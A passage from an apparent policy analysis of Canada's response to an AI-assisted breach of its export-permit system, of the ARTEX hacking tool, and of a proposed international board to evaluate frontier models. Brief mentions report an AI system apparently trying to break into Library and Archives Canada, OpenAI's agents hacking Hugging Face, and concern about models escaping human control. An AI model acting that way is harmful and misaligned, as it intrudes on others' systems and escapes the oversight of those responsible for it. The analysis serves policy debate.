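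Those documents could be sensitive. Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system* reported that exporters submitted more than 5,700 permits through the system in 2025, nearly 3,500 of them for munitions. It also reported that the hackers had obtained the files, but the government has been less definite. Infosecurity Magazine's *Canada Says Export Permit Breach Affected 125,000 Documents* noted that Anand did not say in the update whether anyone had copied information from the system, what the documents contained or how the attackers got in. Carney acknowledged that some data had been compromised.

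#### What is known about the use of AI

The only public evidence that the attackers used AI is the government's statement that this "appears" to be the case. Officials haven't explained why they think so or named the attackers, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026). AI use is also hard to recognise from outside. A server's records may show thousands of fast, varied requests, but ordinary attack software can produce those too.

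A warning from nine days earlier makes the government's suspicion plausible. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) describes tools that combine AI with conventional hacking software. One of them, ARTEX, accounted for about 46% of the infrastructure the centre had found worldwide for such tools. Servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months. But the centre had not attributed this activity to anyone, and the government has not linked it to NEXCOL.

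The centre also said that cyberattacks are not yet fully autonomous, because people still choose the targets, set the aims and supervise the operation. AI tools do more of the remaining work, so defenders have less time. If a department takes 14 days to install a security update, and attackers take 10 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes, the department is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the department is exposed for 13 days.

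An earlier incident may have involved an AI system acting with less human direction. *AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have breached Canada's military export system, government says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in early October the research firm Transluce warned Canada that an AI system seemed to have tried to break into Library and Archives Canada. The Canadian security agency said there was no indication that AI agents had breached government systems.

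#### The response

The Treasury Board Secretariat warned that it might take public websites offline while departments installed security updates. It has also issued departments a direction on cyber security in what it calls the frontier AI era. Anand said she would raise joint responses with other NATO foreign ministers on 2 December. Carney promised to say more later that week, and Solomon announced the $2 million for research at CAISI. Global News reported that he declined to give details of the investigation.

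None of these measures affects the companies that develop the models, and it isn't clear that anything could have stopped this attack at the source. Officials haven't said which AI model the attackers used, if any. The developer of ARTEX stopped publishing its code on 8 October, but by then people had copied the project more than 12,000 times. Pre-release testing might have revealed what the underlying models could do for an attacker, but it doesn't remove tools already in circulation.

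Faster updates would help wherever the model was built because, according to the secretariat, many of the techniques and flaws that AI-enabled attackers exploit are already well known. Updates are also the only defence Canada fully controls, so waiting for an international agreement before paying for them would be a mistake.

### The proposed stability board

In mid-September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the American company Hugging Face and AI executives had called for slower development, Carney suggested an AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said the board would evaluate models before their release to make sure they work as intended (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

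In Budget 2026, the government said only that it was "exploring" a Technology Stability Board that would assess whether advanced AI models are safe and remain under human control, BetaKit reported. BetaKit's list of budget measures shows no money for the board.

#### How the financial board works

The Financial Stability Board has no legal force. The G20 countries set it up in 2009 after the global financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen countries belong to it, along with international bodies. It works roughly like this:

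1. Members compare what they see in their own markets and identify dangers that cross borders.
2. They agree on a recommendation by consensus.
3. Each country writes the recommendation into its own rules.
4. The board reviews who has done so and publishes the results, which puts pressure on the others.

Every year, for example, the board lists about thirty banks whose failure could damage the world economy. A bank in the lowest group has to hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $600 billion of those assets needs another $6 billion to absorb losses. The board can't make the bank comply, but the national regulator can, for instance by limiting its dividends.

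The weakness of this system is that countries can hold back from applying the rules when others do. In February 2025, Canada's bank regulator postponed part of an agreed international capital rule, partly because it was uncertain when other countries would apply it. A voluntary AI standard would face at least as much pressure to hold back, since governments regard AI as a race.

#### Does the comparison hold?

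Carney's comparison fits the problem, because a dangerous model from California can hurt a pensioner in Halifax just as a bank failure in New York can. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the financial board, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". He also warned that many countries have no protocols for dealing with frontier models (Fitzgerald 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). A board without a treaty could also start work fairly quickly and deal with a small number of companies.

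The comparison is much weaker on how such a board would get things done:

| | Financial Stability Board | Technology Stability Board, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Monitors the financial system and recommends common rules | Evaluates individual models before release |
| Access to confidential information | National regulators have a legal right to see banks' records | Mostly up to the developers |
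| Who acts on a finding | National regulators, who can issue orders | In Canada, nobody with clear authority |
| What it measures | Capital, debt and other quantities with agreed definitions | No agreed measure of whether a model remains under human control |
| Status | At work since 2009 | A proposal |

The first row matters because the financial board, which Carney used to chair, doesn't inspect banks one by one. A body that tested every major model would be closer to an international inspectorate. If six developers each released a major model every three months, it would have 24 models a year to test, or about one every two weeks. A committee that works by consensus can't do that, but it could agree on the tests and leave national institutes to run them.

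Those institutes would still need access to unreleased models. Governments could legally require developers based in their countries to provide it, but the only one based in Canada is Cohere. Developers would also worry about security, because each additional government with access could leak their secrets. After the NEXCOL breach, an American company could reasonably doubt Canada's ability to protect its most sensitive information. Testers could address part of this concern by working on the developer's own computers, so that the model never leaves the company.

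The board's findings would also have to lead to action. If the board concluded that a model could escape human control, a member country with a law allowing it could block the model's release, but Canada has no such law and could only publish the warning or ask the company to wait. Canada would have a stronger case abroad if it first passed its own narrow law on frontier models.

#### Who supports it?

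No other government seems to have publicly agreed to join the board. The closest to an endorsement came from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who said Europe would work with Canada and others on model evaluation, early warnings and AI security. European support could be valuable because EU law puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, but she did not commit to a new institution.

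Carney also raised AI governance in China, where he met President Xi Jinping on 17 November. A Canadian summary of the meeting said the two would strengthen cooperation on AI governance but gave no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the next day, Carney proposed common methods for monitoring AI incidents and sharing lessons from them. He called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026).

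The main obstacle is the United States. President Donald Trump has dismissed calls for AI regulation as the product of a conspiracy, and he has his own accord with the companies. Relations with Canada are also poor, since Canada pulled out of trade talks in August. A board without the United States could still test models after their release, including Chinese models that anyone can download, but it would have little chance of seeing an American model before its release.

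Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries want a different approach from Canada's, with common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that governments can create such bodies quickly when they want to. One of its examples is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in 1974, about a year after the oil crisis began.

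That example can support either side of the argument, because the United States led the effort. The Nordic plan would give an agency more authority than Canada's board but is harder to achieve without American consent. The two could be stages of the same project. Willing countries could begin with shared incident reports and tests, then add binding duties once enough of them have laws to enforce those duties. If the two plans competed for members, they would waste the effort of countries that already have little leverage.

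As of 3 December the board was still only an idea, though Solomon wanted to set something up "very quickly".

### Germany, the G7 and the Global Partnership

Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026. They plan to use common AI models, share digital infrastructure, do joint research, and set shared standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI. Canada wants more countries to join. ISED's AI for All presents the alliance as an alternative to the dominant foreign suppliers.

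Shared evaluation standards could give the two countries some influence over American companies. If both governments refused to buy an AI agent unless it had passed the same security test, a developer would have to pass only once to sell to public buyers in two countries with a combined population of about 125 million. That is a stronger incentive than Canada can offer alone. But the standards would have to measure dangerous behaviour as well as reliability, and both governments would have to write them into contracts.

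The alliance doesn't appear to have published any evaluation standard. When the government launched AI for All, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) described the alliance as a way to attract foreign investment, showcase Canadian talent and open new markets. Those aims don't prevent work on safety, but they suggest that economic goals will get the most attention. The clearest safety result of the two countries' cooperation is their joint funding of LawZero.

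Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025, but the AI statement from that June's leaders' summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, was mostly about adoption by small businesses, use in government and AI's energy needs. Two years earlier, under Japan's presidency, the G7 had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Canada could have tried to make that code more demanding while it set the agenda, but Solomon was then moving policy away from warnings and regulation. By the time Carney wanted a safety board, France held the presidency. The United States takes over in 2027, so the G7 is unlikely to create one soon.

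The government plans to stay in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which has merged with the OECD's work on AI. Budget 2026 provides $6.2 million for this, an average of $1.55 million a year, which would pay for about eight officials at $200,000 each. The partnership has let governments compare policies and commission research, but it can't test models or require anything of developers, and there is no obvious case of a company changing a frontier model because of it. At this price, membership is worth keeping for the contacts, provided no one treats it as oversight.

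Of these channels, joint tests with other countries' AI institutes have probably had the most practical effect, though they have changed only the methods that governments use.

### Would Canadian models and data centres help?

The government's other response to dependence on foreign models is to build more AI in Canada. In AI for All, ISED warns that this dependence can create "potential points of leverage", especially in government and defence. The Mythos ban is the best evidence for this. If Canada had had its own model that was nearly as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, its cyber defenders could have carried on regardless of what Washington decided.

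Parliament could also test disclosure rules on domestic developers, since they would be under its jurisdiction, and show other countries that the rules work. If partners wanted Canada's models or computing capacity, Canada would have more to offer in negotiations than a country that only buys AI and has to rely on persuasion.

The first argument against building a Canadian frontier model is that even a safer one wouldn't make American or Chinese models any safer. Attackers would still use whichever tool works best. For cyber defence, a domestic model is useful only if it is nearly as capable as the attackers' models, because a weaker one would miss flaws that theirs find. More frontier developers could also make a global agreement harder to reach, since another government would have a national champion to protect, as Canada already does in Cohere.

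*Federal budget 2025*, an article in The Conversation, argued that the government's AI funding went mostly to adoption and neglected the risks of relying too heavily on AI. That criticism also applies to much of the sovereignty spending, because a Canadian business can rely too heavily on a Canadian model as easily as on a foreign one.

Building domestic capacity is also expensive and wouldn't make Canada fully independent. Bell Canada's planned 1.2-gigawatt hub in Saskatchewan is a $52.5 billion investment, according to Gowling WLG, or nearly $44 million per megawatt. At that rate, the 500 megawatts of computing capacity promised in Budget 2026 would cost about $22 billion, though private investors would provide much of it. The chips would still come from abroad, as ISED acknowledges, so a foreign government could restrict those instead.

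Open-source models are a cheaper way for Canada to gain some independence. Once Canada has downloaded a model, no foreign government can switch it off, and researchers can examine it without asking the developer. ISED makes both arguments for supporting open-source AI, but ARTEX shows the risk, since nobody could withdraw that tool once thousands of people had copied it. Canada could use foreign open models for defence and research without funding the release of new ones that might help attackers. Open models wouldn't fully replace the most capable closed ones, but they would be a useful fallback if Canada lost access to those again.

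Sovereignty spending does more to keep services running than to make AI safe, but it would do more for safety if the government reserved some of the capacity for testing. One percent of the 500 megawatts is 5 megawatts, which could run about 2,500 high-end chips at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. CAISI and university researchers could use them to test any model whose weights are public, including Chinese ones, without anyone's permission.
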